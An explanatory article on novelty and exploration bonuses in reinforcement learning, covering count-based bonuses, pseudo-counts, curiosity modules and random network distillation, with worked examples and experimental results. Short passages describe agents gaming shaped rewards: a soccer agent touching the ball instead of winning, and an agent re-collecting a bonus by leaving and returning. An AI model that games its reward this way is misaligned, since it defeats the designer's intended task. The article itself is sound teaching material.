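# Novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning: making unvisited states look valuable, and what remains when the bonus ends

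## Why an agent needs some value for states it has never seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the current frame of a video game. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and lands in a next state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. The agent can find out which actions are right only by taking them, so it has no evidence of what an unvisited state is worth, yet it must still decide whether to go there. A common remedy is to add a small bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that they look valuable until the agent has tried them.

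Reward that comes later usually counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's prediction of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

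### How estimates spread from state to state

Q-learning is a standard way of getting these predictions from experience. After every step the agent adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it landed in, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap the update closes.

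Murphy applies the rule to a corridor of three cells stacked vertically. The reward is 0 for leaving at the top and 1 for leaving at the bottom. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. In the first episode (one run from start to exit), the agent moves around until it leaves at the bottom, which sets the estimate for "down" in the bottom cell to 1. Every other estimate is still 0. In the second episode, it steps down from the middle cell. That step gives no reward but leads to a cell whose best estimate is now 1, so the estimate for "down" in the middle cell becomes 0.9. In the third episode, the estimate for "down" in the top cell becomes 0.81.

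Using one estimate as the target for correcting another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before an episode ends. It also means that a state's estimated value, right or wrong, affects the estimates for the states that lead to it.

The corridor needs only a table with one entry for each state-action pair. An entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state, so an untried pair keeps the value the designer gave it. Tables become impractical when the states are images, so designers use function approximation instead. A neural network takes in the state and outputs the Q-values, using the same parameters for every state. Training on one state therefore shifts the estimates at others, including states the agent has never reached. Designers use networks for this reason, since a new game frame usually resembles old ones, but it also means that they no longer choose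 the values at unvisited states.

### Two actions and a coin toss

A small example from *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows why initial value estimates matter. It has one state and two actions. Left gives a reward of 0.1, right gives a reward of 1, and both estimates start at zero. Suppose each action ends the episode, so discounting has no effect, and the learning rate is 0.5.

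A greedy agent faces a tie on the first step and picks at random. If it goes left, its estimate for left rises to 0.05 while its estimate for right stays at 0, so it keeps choosing left. The estimate for left climbs towards 0.1, and the agent never discovers that going right gives ten times the reward. If it had gone right first, it would have chosen the best action every time. About half of such agents end up with a tenth of the reward they could have had, however long they train.

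If both estimates start at 2 instead, one trial of left lowers its estimate to 1.05, so the agent switches to right. The estimate for right also falls, but only towards 1. After five trials it is 1.03, slightly below the estimate for left, so the agent tries left again. That lowers the estimate for left to about 0.58, and the agent takes right from then on. Whichever action the first coin toss picks, the agent tries left twice and right five times in the first seven steps, then settles on the better action.

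(A start of 0.5 would have been enough here, because a reward of 0.1 pulls the estimate for left below that. But the designer does not know the rewards in advance. The safe choice is a number that no true value can exceed. If no single reward is above 1, no discounted total is above 1/(1 − γ), which comes to 100 for γ = 0.99.)

An optimistic value is an estimate that a designer deliberately sets at or above the true value, so that the agent will try the action and learn its actual value. The simplest way to get one is to start with high values. In a network these do not last, as Rashid and colleagues show, because training on visited states soon changes the values of unvisited ones too. Even in a table they encourage exploration only once, so the agent will not notice if an action it has stopped trying later becomes more rewarding. In *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement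 Learning*, Dey, Ault and Sharon (2024) keep renewing the optimism instead. They report that their method beat existing exploration strategies on four of six benchmark tasks and matched the best of them on the other two.

### When reward is rare

A simpler way to get the agent unstuck from left is to make it act at random now and then, say on one step in ten. Eventually it will try right, and its updated value estimates will then lead it to choose right even when it isn't acting at random.

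This works badly when reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action. In the corridor, every update replaced a 0 with a 0 until the agent first left by the bottom, but with only three cells that phase was short. Suppose instead that a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time and a return to the start after any mistake. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and until they do, the agent has nothing to learn from. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but some come close enough to matter. Murphy notes that one popular test of fast learning on Atari video games leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and similar games because they require more exploration.

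Random steps also aren't directed toward new states. An agent that takes a fixed share of its steps at random explores just as often in a room it has crossed a thousand times as in one it has just entered. Because each random step is independent of the last, the agent tends to keep changing course when a long run in one direction would have taken it somewhere new.

A novelty bonus steers an agent toward unfamiliar states and actions by adding more value the less familiar they are. Some designers add the bonus to the extrinsic reward, which is the reward that defines the task, such as points in a game. The bonus is then called an intrinsic reward. Others add it directly to the value estimate when the agent chooses an action. When the states and actions fit in a small table, methods with bonuses based on visit counts have been proven to learn efficiently.

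The learning rule applies the same update to any reward r, whether intrinsic or extrinsic, as Barto (2012) stresses in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Barto doubts that anyone can sharply separate the two in animals and prefers to think of a continuum. A programmed bonus is easy to distinguish from extrinsic reward because the designer wrote the two terms separately.

Adding reward is risky, though. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent gets a small extra reward for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball repeatedly because that earns more reward than trying to win.

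A known fix for this failure is to assign a number Φ to every state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. With γ = 1, the extra reward for going to the ball and away again then sums to zero, because the agent loses on leaving what it gained on arriving. Murphy reports a proof that extra reward of this form changes the total by no more than a constant, and another that, when values are stored in a table, it has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ. So this kind of extra reward acts only as an initial guess, which experience then corrects.

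The usual novelty bonus rewards the agent for arriving at a state and subtracts nothing when it leaves. The bonus is meant to shrink as the state becomes familiar. If it doesn't, the agent can keep collecting it by leaving and returning.

### Too high on purpose and too high by mistake

Value estimates can also be too high unintentionally. The Q-learning update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be one that noise has pushed up. Murphy gives an example in which this misleads the agent. Going right from the start ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worse on average. But after a few trials some of those actions will have given high rewards by luck, and because the update uses the highest estimate, the agent goes left.

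Networks add another source of error, because their outputs can be badly wrong away from the training data, and unvisited states are by definition away from it. Murphy reproduces an experiment in which a small network was trained on points in a circle of radius 0.5 to output each point's distance from the centre. Outside the circle, its outputs were far too high until the experimenters added a layer that keeps them within bounds.

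A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of why the estimate is high. If it heads for an unfamiliar room, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a bonus added by the designer or an accidental overestimate.

A novelty bonus and an accidental overestimate behave differently once the agent starts visiting the state. A designer ties the bonus to familiarity, so each visit reduces it. Visits will often correct an overestimate too, since real rewards start to enter the update, but they need not. In Murphy's left-or-right case, each new update takes a fresh maximum over noisy estimates and so brings back some of the bias. Murphy also describes a worse case, a classic example with seven states where every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. If the agent bootstraps with shared parameters, on data from a policy other than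 the one it is evaluating, the parameters grow without limit and the estimates get worse with more experience.

### What a visit is worth

Unfamiliarity matters because an agent tends to know little about unfamiliar states, and more data can remove only some of that uncertainty. The removable part is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, someone who has never played a particular slot machine does not know how often it pays out, but can learn this by playing. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes. After a million plays, the player knows the payout rate very well but still cannot predict the next play. A sensible agent would therefore try to reduce only its epistemic uncertainty.

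Not all epistemic uncertainty is worth removing. The value of information is the gain in expected future reward from knowing more before making later choices. For example, a prospector pays for a test drill because they will use the result to choose where to dig.

A slight change to the two-action example shows how much exploring can be worth. Suppose the agent knows that left gives a reward of 0.1. Right gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the chance that it gives 1 is 5 per cent. The expected reward for right is then 0.05, so a greedy agent goes left even if its estimates are perfectly accurate. Over ten choices, without discounting, it collects 1.0 in total. An agent that first tries right, then repeats whichever action is better, loses 0.05 on average on the first choice. But if right gives 1, the agent gains an extra 0.9 on each of the nine remaining choices, which adds 0.405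 on average. Its expected total is 1.355. With only one choice left, trying right would lose 0.05 on average, because the agent would have no later choice in which to use what it learned.

In principle, an agent could calculate exactly when to explore and when to stop. Murphy describes how the agent would treat its beliefs about the environment as part of the state and plan over how those beliefs will change. Such an agent would need no bonus, but the calculation is infeasible for most sizable problems.

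A novelty bonus is a crude substitute for the value of information, but it is easy to compute. The bonus for an unvisited state is as large on the agent's last step as on its first, even though the agent cannot use what it learns on the last step. The bonus also does not distinguish an unfamiliar room that might hold the goal from one that could not.

### A means that enters the arithmetic as an end

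Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, like a bus ticket, and terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake, as the company of the friend you take the bus to see may be. Q-values contain both. In the corridor, stepping down from the top cell gives no reward, so its Q-value of 0.81 is purely instrumental and comes from the reward at the bottom exit. If the exit stopped giving a reward and the agent kept training on every cell, that 0.81 would fall toward zero.

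Barto points to the parallel in animal learning. A secondary reinforcer is a stimulus that has become rewarding because it was repeatedly paired with a primary reinforcer, such as food. It loses its reinforcing effect unless the two are paired again from time to time.

The designer uses a novelty bonus only as a means of finding extrinsic reward, since some visits to unfamiliar states uncover it. But the bonus is added to the reward r, so the update treats it the same way as the task's own reward. For the agent, the bonus is therefore an end, and other states acquire instrumental value by leading to the bonus.

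Barto describes something similar in evolution. Exploring helps an animal survive and breed, but only indirectly and uncertainly. Natural selection has made exploring rewarding in itself, so the animal doesn't first have to learn what it is good for. Singh and colleagues ran computer simulations that scored reward functions by a separate measure of fitness across many environments. Barto concludes from these that rewarding exploration and play can leave an agent fitter than rewarding basic needs alone.

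An animal keeps its reward system, but a designer's novelty bonus is meant to be temporary. It shrinks as states become familiar, or the designer switches it off, and the trained agent may then face new situations in which novelty earns no reward. The designer used the bonus only as a means, but the agent was trained as if it were an end, which raises the question of how the agent behaves once the bonus is gone.

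## Bonuses based on counting visits

An agent's behavior after a bonus ends depends partly on how the designer computed the bonus. The simplest method counts how many times the agent has taken action a in state s, written N(s, a), and shrinks the bonus for that pair as the count grows.

### From high starting values to confidence intervals

High starting values have a similar effect without a counter. In the two-action example, where both estimates started at 2 and the learning rate was 0.5, each visit removed half of the remaining excess, so less than a thousandth of the original excess was left after ten visits. The learning rate fixes this pace, so the optimism fades equally fast however much the reward varies. Ten visits may be plenty if the reward never varies but far too few if it varies a lot.

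*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives the agent a model of its environment, a table of the rewards and next states that each action leads to. The table initially lists the highest possible reward for every action in every state. The agent plans the best policy for this table and follows it, which draws it towards actions it has not yet tried. Once it has taken an action in a state a set number of times, it replaces that entry with what it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that the agent can reach near-optimal average reward in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, rather than exponentially.

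R-MAX ignores an action's results until the action has been tried a threshold number of times. If the threshold is 50, an action that has earned no reward in 49 tries is still treated as if it earns the maximum reward. Rao and Whiteson, who propose an alternative called V-MAX, add that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

Interval estimation uses an action's results from the first try onward. It comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each machine, the agent computes a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true mean payout, and it plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, the interval after n plays extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the average so far, and it contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ =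 0.05, this distance is 1.36/√n, which is 1.36 after one play and 0.14 after a hundred. Most count bonuses get their square root from this formula, in which halving the width takes four times as many plays.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to environments with many states. Their first algorithm, MBIE, computes one interval for each action's reward and another for the probabilities of its next states, then plans for the most favourable environment that fits inside all of them. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, plans with the observed averages and adds a bonus:

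Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

R̂ is the average reward so far, and T̂ is the share of past tries that led to each next state s′. The constant β sets the size of the bonus. A pair with N = 0 gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Because the bonus is part of the equation for Q, an agent will cross several familiar rooms to reach a door it has rarely opened.

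Strehl and Littman suspect that MBIE-EB learns slightly more slowly than MBIE but needs less computation. They proved that, under either algorithm, the agent's policy is with high probability more than a small margin ε worse than the best one on only a polynomial number of steps. The bound for MBIE contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 10¹² for γ = 0.99, so it rules out exponential growth in the number of these steps but is of little use for predicting how long a real run will take. It also doesn't limit when these steps happen. An agent may take a very long time to reach some part of the environment, and it will make its mistakes there when it arrives.

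### Why optimism works

Suppose that every action's estimated value, including its bonus, is at least as high as its true value. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, and so at least as high as the best action's true value. The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it overestimated the action it took.

If that overestimate is small, the agent has chosen well. If it is large, the agent may have chosen badly, but it gets data on the action whose estimate was wrong. An estimate that is too low can keep the agent from getting that data, which is why some agents in the two-action example never stopped going left.

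The square root also limits how much reward the agent loses in total. Suppose that after n visits an action's overestimate is at most 2β/√n (the bonus itself, plus an error of up to the same size in the average reward). Over N visits, these overestimates add up to less than 4β√N. With β = 1 and 10,000 visits, the agent loses at most 400 in total, or 0.04 per visit, and this per-visit limit keeps falling as visits increase.

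This example uses β = 1 and holds both estimates fixed to isolate the effect of the bonus. A familiar action has an estimate of 1.0 after 100 visits, and the bonus raises its total to 1.10. A new action has an estimate of 0.5 after one visit, and the bonus raises its total to 1.50.

| Steps taken | Familiar action: visits and total | New action: visits and total | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 visits, 1.100 | 1 visit, 1.500 | new |
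| 1 | 100 visits, 1.100 | 2 visits, 1.207 | new |
| 2 | 100 visits, 1.100 | 3 visits, 1.077 | familiar |
| 70 | 168 visits, 1.0772 | 3 visits, 1.0774 | new |
| 71 | 168 visits, 1.077 | 4 visits, 1.000 | familiar |

The agent leaves the new action after its third visit and takes the familiar one 68 times in a row. Each visit slightly lowers the familiar action's bonus. At 168 visits, the familiar action's total drops below the new action's total of 1.077, and the agent tries the new action once more. It never does so again, because the new action's total is now exactly 1.0 and the familiar action's total is always slightly higher.

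In a real run the estimates would also change, and a good result on any of those visits would have kept the agent there longer. Still, four visits are few if the reward is noisy. With β = 2, the agent would have tried the new action 16 times before dropping it for good, because the number of visits grows with the square of β. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1 gives an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true mean with a probability of only about 73 per cent. Proofs therefore use a larger β, which usually grows slowly with the length of the run.

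### Q-learning with a proven bound

R-MAX and MBIE-EB both store a model, and its size grows with the square of the number of states. Q-learning stores only the Q-values. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, showed that it can explore almost as efficiently if it has the right bonus. They consider episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, so no total can exceed H. Every estimate starts at H. When the agent takes action a in state s for the n-th time at a given step of the episode, it makes the update

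Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + V(s′) + c√(H³ι/n) ]

V(s′) is the highest estimate available in the next state, capped at H. The last term is the bonus, in which c is a constant and ι is log(SAT/p). S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and p is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Jin and colleagues call this algorithm UCB-H, for upper confidence bound and Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the bonus its 1/√n factor.

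The learning rate α is (H + 1)/(H + n). It equals 1 on the first visit, so the first update erases the starting value of H, and after that the optimism must come from the bonus. On later visits α is larger than 1/n, the rate that would give a plain average. A plain average would weight the earliest targets as much as the latest, although the agent computed the early ones when its estimates for the next state were still poor. With α, most of the weight is on roughly the last 1/H of the visits.

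Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, no estimate falls below the true value. They then use the argument about optimism to bound the regret, the total expected reward the agent misses compared with the best policy. The regret of UCB-H is at most a constant times √(H⁴SATι). Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles this bound, so the bound on the average loss per step roughly halves. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(H²SAT), so the bound for UCB-H is about a factor of H above the best possible. A second version, whose bonus also accounts for how much the next state's value varies, comes within a factor of about √H for long runs.

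Random exploration does far worse. Jin and colleagues describe a "combination lock" in which only one sequence of H/2 actions leads to any reward, a general form of the earlier task of 20 correct choices in a row. Q-learning that starts with value estimates of zero and relies on occasional random steps needs on the order of A^(H/2) episodes to find the reward.

The bonus in the proof is very large, however. With H = 10, 100 states, 4 actions, a million steps, p = 0.01 and c = 1, the bonus is about 156/√n, so an action needs about 244 visits before its bonus drops below 10, the largest total reward possible in an episode. An experimenter who wants results sooner will choose a smaller constant and give up the guarantee.

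### When no state comes up twice

A raw frame from an Atari game has 210 × 160 pixels with 128 possible colours each. Even after an experimenter shrinks it to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, there are about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible frames. One moving enemy or a change in the score can produce a frame the agent has never seen. The exact count for a frame is therefore almost always zero, so nearly every frame earns the same bonus and the bonus no longer guides exploration.

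*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exact count with a pseudo-count. The method starts from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible frame based on the frames so far. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a frame, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same frame after that frame occurs once more.

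If the model were a plain table of frequencies, a frame with N sightings among n observations would have ρ = N/n, and one more sighting would make ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues require both equations to hold for any density model and treat N and n as the unknowns. From the first equation, n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

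For a frame seen once in 100 observations, ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101. The numerator is 1/100 × 99/101, or 99/10,100. The denominator is 2/101 − 1/100, which is also 99/10,100. So N = 1, which matches the actual count.

The formula becomes useful when the model generalizes. Suppose a new frame resembles many earlier ones, so the model already gives it a probability of 0.01, and seeing it once raises this only to 0.011. Its pseudo-count is then about 9.9, although its exact count is 0. The pseudo-count is high when one more sighting hardly changes the model.

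The pseudo-count depends on how the model learns. If the model's probability for a frame falls after a sighting, the count is negative, which is meaningless. Ostrovski and colleagues point out in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) that the theory also requires the model to learn more slowly over time. Suppose instead that every sighting moves the probability ρ a fixed 1 per cent of the way towards 1, so that ρ′ = 0.99ρ + 0.01. The formula then reduces to N = 99ρ. A frame that makes up a hundredth of the agent's experience keeps a pseudo-count of about 1 however often it appears, so its bonus never shrinks.

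Even with a suitable model, a pseudo-count is only roughly proportional to a real count. Bellemare and colleagues tested theirs on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. They had the agent alternate between standing still for 250,000 frames and walking toward the far side for 250,000. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero on the first visit, grew on average in line with real visits, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the start. By the end, the agent had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them differed from the ratio between the real counts.

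A pseudo-count bonus also never reaches zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a model that starts with one imaginary sighting of each of four labels, and gets a pseudo-count of exactly N + 1, where N is the number of earlier real sightings of the label. If the agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) at each sighting, its total bonus grows without limit while its average per step goes to zero. For a single label, 10,000 sightings give a total of about 199, and the last one adds 0.01.

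### Other ways to count

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Tang and colleagues (2017) turned each state into a hash code, a short label that a fixed rule computes from a longer input, and kept a count for each code. One simple rule would be to take 16 random weighted sums of the pixels and record only whether each sum is positive or negative. This sorts all possible frames into 65,536 groups, and similar frames tend to share a group. If there are too few groups, a new room may share its count with an old one, and if there are too many, most counts are zero again. Tang and colleagues tried simple hash functions and a learned code suited to the task, on Atari games and on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces.

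A third approach, which Rashid and colleagues attribute to Machado and colleagues, uses the successor representation. For each state, it lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits discounted. In large environments, successor features predict features of future states instead of the states themselves. The agent learns these predictions by bootstrapping, just as it learns Q-values. If they start at zero, they grow with experience, so their size can serve as a count. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a state that the agent passes once per episode has an entry for itself of 0.1 after one visit, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. The entry levels off at 1, so its size indicates the number of visits only while the agent is still learning it.

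Other designers changed what the agent counts. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Martin and colleagues (2017) built the density model on features of the state instead of the raw state. Rashid and colleagues mention a method by Choi and colleagues that learns features for the parts of the screen the agent can control. These choices matter because the agent treats two states as equally familiar whenever the counting method cannot tell them apart. The density model of Bellemare and colleagues predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, so it measures how unusual a picture looks, regardless of how much the picture matters to the task.

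A more recent method estimates visit counts from coin flips. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) credits the idea to Lobel and colleagues (2023). The method flips a coin at every visit to a state, records +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the state. Because the flips are random, the network can do no better than output the average of those it has seen. After n visits, that average is typically about 1/√n away from zero, so it shrinks at the same rate as the bonus. One network's output may be close to zero by chance, so the method averages the squared outputs of several.

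### Montezuma's Revenge in 2016

Bellemare and colleagues tested their bonus on five Atari games that random exploration handles badly. The hardest was Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. In the first room alone, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Most published agents had an average score close to zero in this game.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count of the current frame. It was 0.5 for a new frame, about 0.05 for a frame with a pseudo-count of 1, and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. The experimenters chose 0.05 after a rough search over several values. The agent was a Double DQN, a network trained by a form of Q-learning that reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. The experimenters mixed its bootstrapped targets with the total reward the agent collected in the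 rest of the episode. They averaged the results over five runs.

Over 50 million frames of training, the agents with the bonus visited 15 different rooms and those without it visited 2. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than anything reported before. One run reached 6,600. The bonus also led to quick progress in Venture, another of the five games. The experimenters tested high starting values as an alternative, which helped in Freeway but did about as well as no bonus in the other games.

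The gap between 15 rooms and 2 is strong evidence that the bonus changed where the agent went, but the score depended on more than exploration. When the experimenters left out the mixing with actual rewards, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the one without it, but the network could not keep its value estimates accurate and performance soon fell. With a different learning algorithm, A3C, the agent with the bonus averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames if an episode continued after the loss of a life, and only 142.5 if each lost life ended the episode.

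The same A3C experiments covered 60 games. A3C failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 of them without the bonus and in 10 with it. The median score was slightly higher with the bonus, but average scores were lower in some games. In H.E.R.O. the average fell from about 32,600 to 15,100, and in Up and Down it fell from about 34,400 to 8,700.

Bellemare and colleagues also compared bonuses that decay at different rates. Over 200 million frames, a bonus of 1/√N did better than no bonus and better than one based on how much seeing a state improves the density model's prediction. A bonus of 1/N did poorly, and they suspect that it shrinks too abruptly. This fits an earlier proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus limited to a constant divided by N can guarantee efficient learning in every environment. In the example with β = 1, a 1/N bonus would have made the agent leave the new action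 after its second visit, when that action's total was 1.00 against 1.01 for the alternative, and never return.

Later work mostly improved the counting or applied it to new tasks. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the pixel model with a neural network, and found that mixing in actual rewards helped exploration in games with sparse rewards. Random network distillation uses a network's prediction error as the bonus instead of an explicit count. *Count Counts* (2025) adapted the coin-flip method to language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. It gives one bonus for a whole written answer. If each of H steps contributes a variance of 1, the bonus is √H, the standard deviation of their sum, whereas adding a separate bonus for each step would give H. The method also filters the bonus in three stages and scales it down, because a bonus on nearly every step can lead the model to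 explore aimlessly and can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs for R-MAX, MBIE-EB and UCB-H assume a finite table of states and actions and an environment whose rules do not change. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that similar results exist for linear models, where confidence sets over features replace counts. Methods with guarantees for more general function approximation also exist, but they are not computationally efficient. Bellemare and colleagues write that they are confident pseudo-counts could support proofs beyond tables, but they do not prove this.

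The counts must also be correct. If a table counts two states as one, visiting either shrinks the bonus for both. The value estimate for a rarely visited state may then fall below its true value, and the argument for optimism fails. Counts can also be too low, since a source of endless random images can keep pseudo-counts low indefinitely.

Finally, the bonus has to be updated as the count rises. UCB-H computes a bonus at each visit and uses it immediately, but a DQN stores its experiences and trains on them again later. If it stores a bonus of 1 from the first visit to a state and replays that experience after the hundredth, it trains towards a bonus ten times too large. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the count whenever the network trains on a stored experience.

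Recomputing corrects the targets, but the network still needs time to fit them. Bellemare and colleagues observe that their DQN learned much more slowly than the density model that supplied its counts. The bonus for a frame can therefore shrink as the frame becomes familiar, before the network's value estimates reflect the change. This lag has no known limit in a deep network, whereas in UCB-H an estimate can exceed the true value only by an amount that shrinks with visits, plus any excess carried back from the estimates for later states.

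## Bonuses based on prediction error

Visits to states are hard to count when the states are images, so some designers instead train a network to predict something about each state the agent reaches and use the network's error as the bonus. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar states and to shrink as the network trains on more experience from them.

An obvious thing to predict is what happens next. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, tried this with a DQN on 14 Atari games, and their agents learned significantly faster than agents that only took occasional random steps. In one game the model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so resurfacing earned a high bonus and the agent eventually learned to do it at the right time. The method had trouble when a game changed abruptly, because the model could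 not adapt fast enough and nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

Many changes in an image have nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so a bonus based on pixel errors would stay high even though the leaves don't affect the agent. The paper's intrinsic curiosity module therefore predicts features instead of pixels. A network φ turns each state s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s), and two more networks use these lists.

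The inverse model takes the features of two consecutive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and outputs a probability for each action that could have led from one to the other. Training compares this output with the action the agent took, then adjusts both the inverse model and φ. For example, if the walls slide to the right in its view, the agent probably turned left, so φ has to keep information about where the walls are. The leaves don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push φ to keep information about them.

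The forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and outputs a prediction φ̂(s′) of the next state's features. Its error gives the bonus:

bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean that the differences are squared and added up, and η sets the size of the bonus. If the prediction for two features is (0.5, 0.5) and the actual result is (0.2, 0.9), the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25. With η = 1, the bonus is half that, or 0.125.

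The forward model alone could not train the features, because φ could give every state the same list of numbers. The forward model would soon predict that list perfectly, and the bonus would vanish everywhere. The inverse model prevents this because it could not infer the action from identical features.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a version of the 3D game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. It received a reward of 1 for the vest and nothing for anything else, and an episode ended after 2,100 steps. All agents learned by A3C, the algorithm from some of the pseudo-count experiments, with three runs per method. When agents started at any of 17 places, some close to the vest, those with the module learned faster. In the "sparse" setting they always started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route:

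| Method, sparse setting | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A3C with the curiosity module | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TRPO, no bonus | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |

TRPO is another learning algorithm, and VIME is a bonus based on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. Pathak and colleagues took both results from another paper with a different set-up, so only the comparison between the two A3C rows isolates the effect of a bonus.

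A simpler bonus based on pixel errors did about as well as the full module in this setting. The learned features helped when the agent started in a room 350 steps from the vest. From there, the full module reached a perfect score in two out of three runs, while the pixel bonus and plain A3C never succeeded. The learned features also helped when white noise covered 40 per cent of the image. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers, none of the agents found the vest, so the improvement came from tying the bonus to the agent's experience rather than from merely disturbing the reward.

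They also trained agents on the bonus alone. In Super Mario Bros., these agents got through more than 30 per cent of the first level, and part of what they learned carried over to new levels. The agents learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because a player who dies early sees only the familiar opening of the level. Crossing a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agents never crossed it, so they never received a bonus from the other side that could have taught them to try.

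### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces predicting the future with an arbitrary problem that has a fixed answer. A target network with random weights, which is never trained, turns each observation into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers for the observations the agent encounters. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

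Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for the first view of a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.4). The bonus is 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6. After some training on that view, the predictor might output (0.28, −1.1), and the bonus falls to about 0.01. The predictor uses the same parameters for every observation, so this training also reduces the error for similar views, including some the agent has not yet seen.

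To check that the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits. Most were zeros, and the rest were of one other digit, whose number they varied while keeping the total fixed. The more examples of that digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error was on new images of it. This also answers the objection that the predictor might learn to copy the target on every possible input, so that even unseen states would earn no bonus. A predictor with the right weights could do that, but ordinary training did not find those weights.

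They list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The network has trained on too few similar examples.
- The answer is random.
- The network lacks the information or the capacity to produce the answer.
- Training has failed to find the best weights.

Prediction error is a good reason to explore only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Random network distillation removes two other causes of error, because the target always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor can be large enough to match it. Error can still come from failures in training.

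Unlike a count bonus, a prediction-error bonus has no fixed relation to the number of visits, because how quickly it falls depends on how fast the designer trains the predictor. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the data, for example a quarter of it with 128 copies. Otherwise the bonus might have disappeared before the policy had learned from it.

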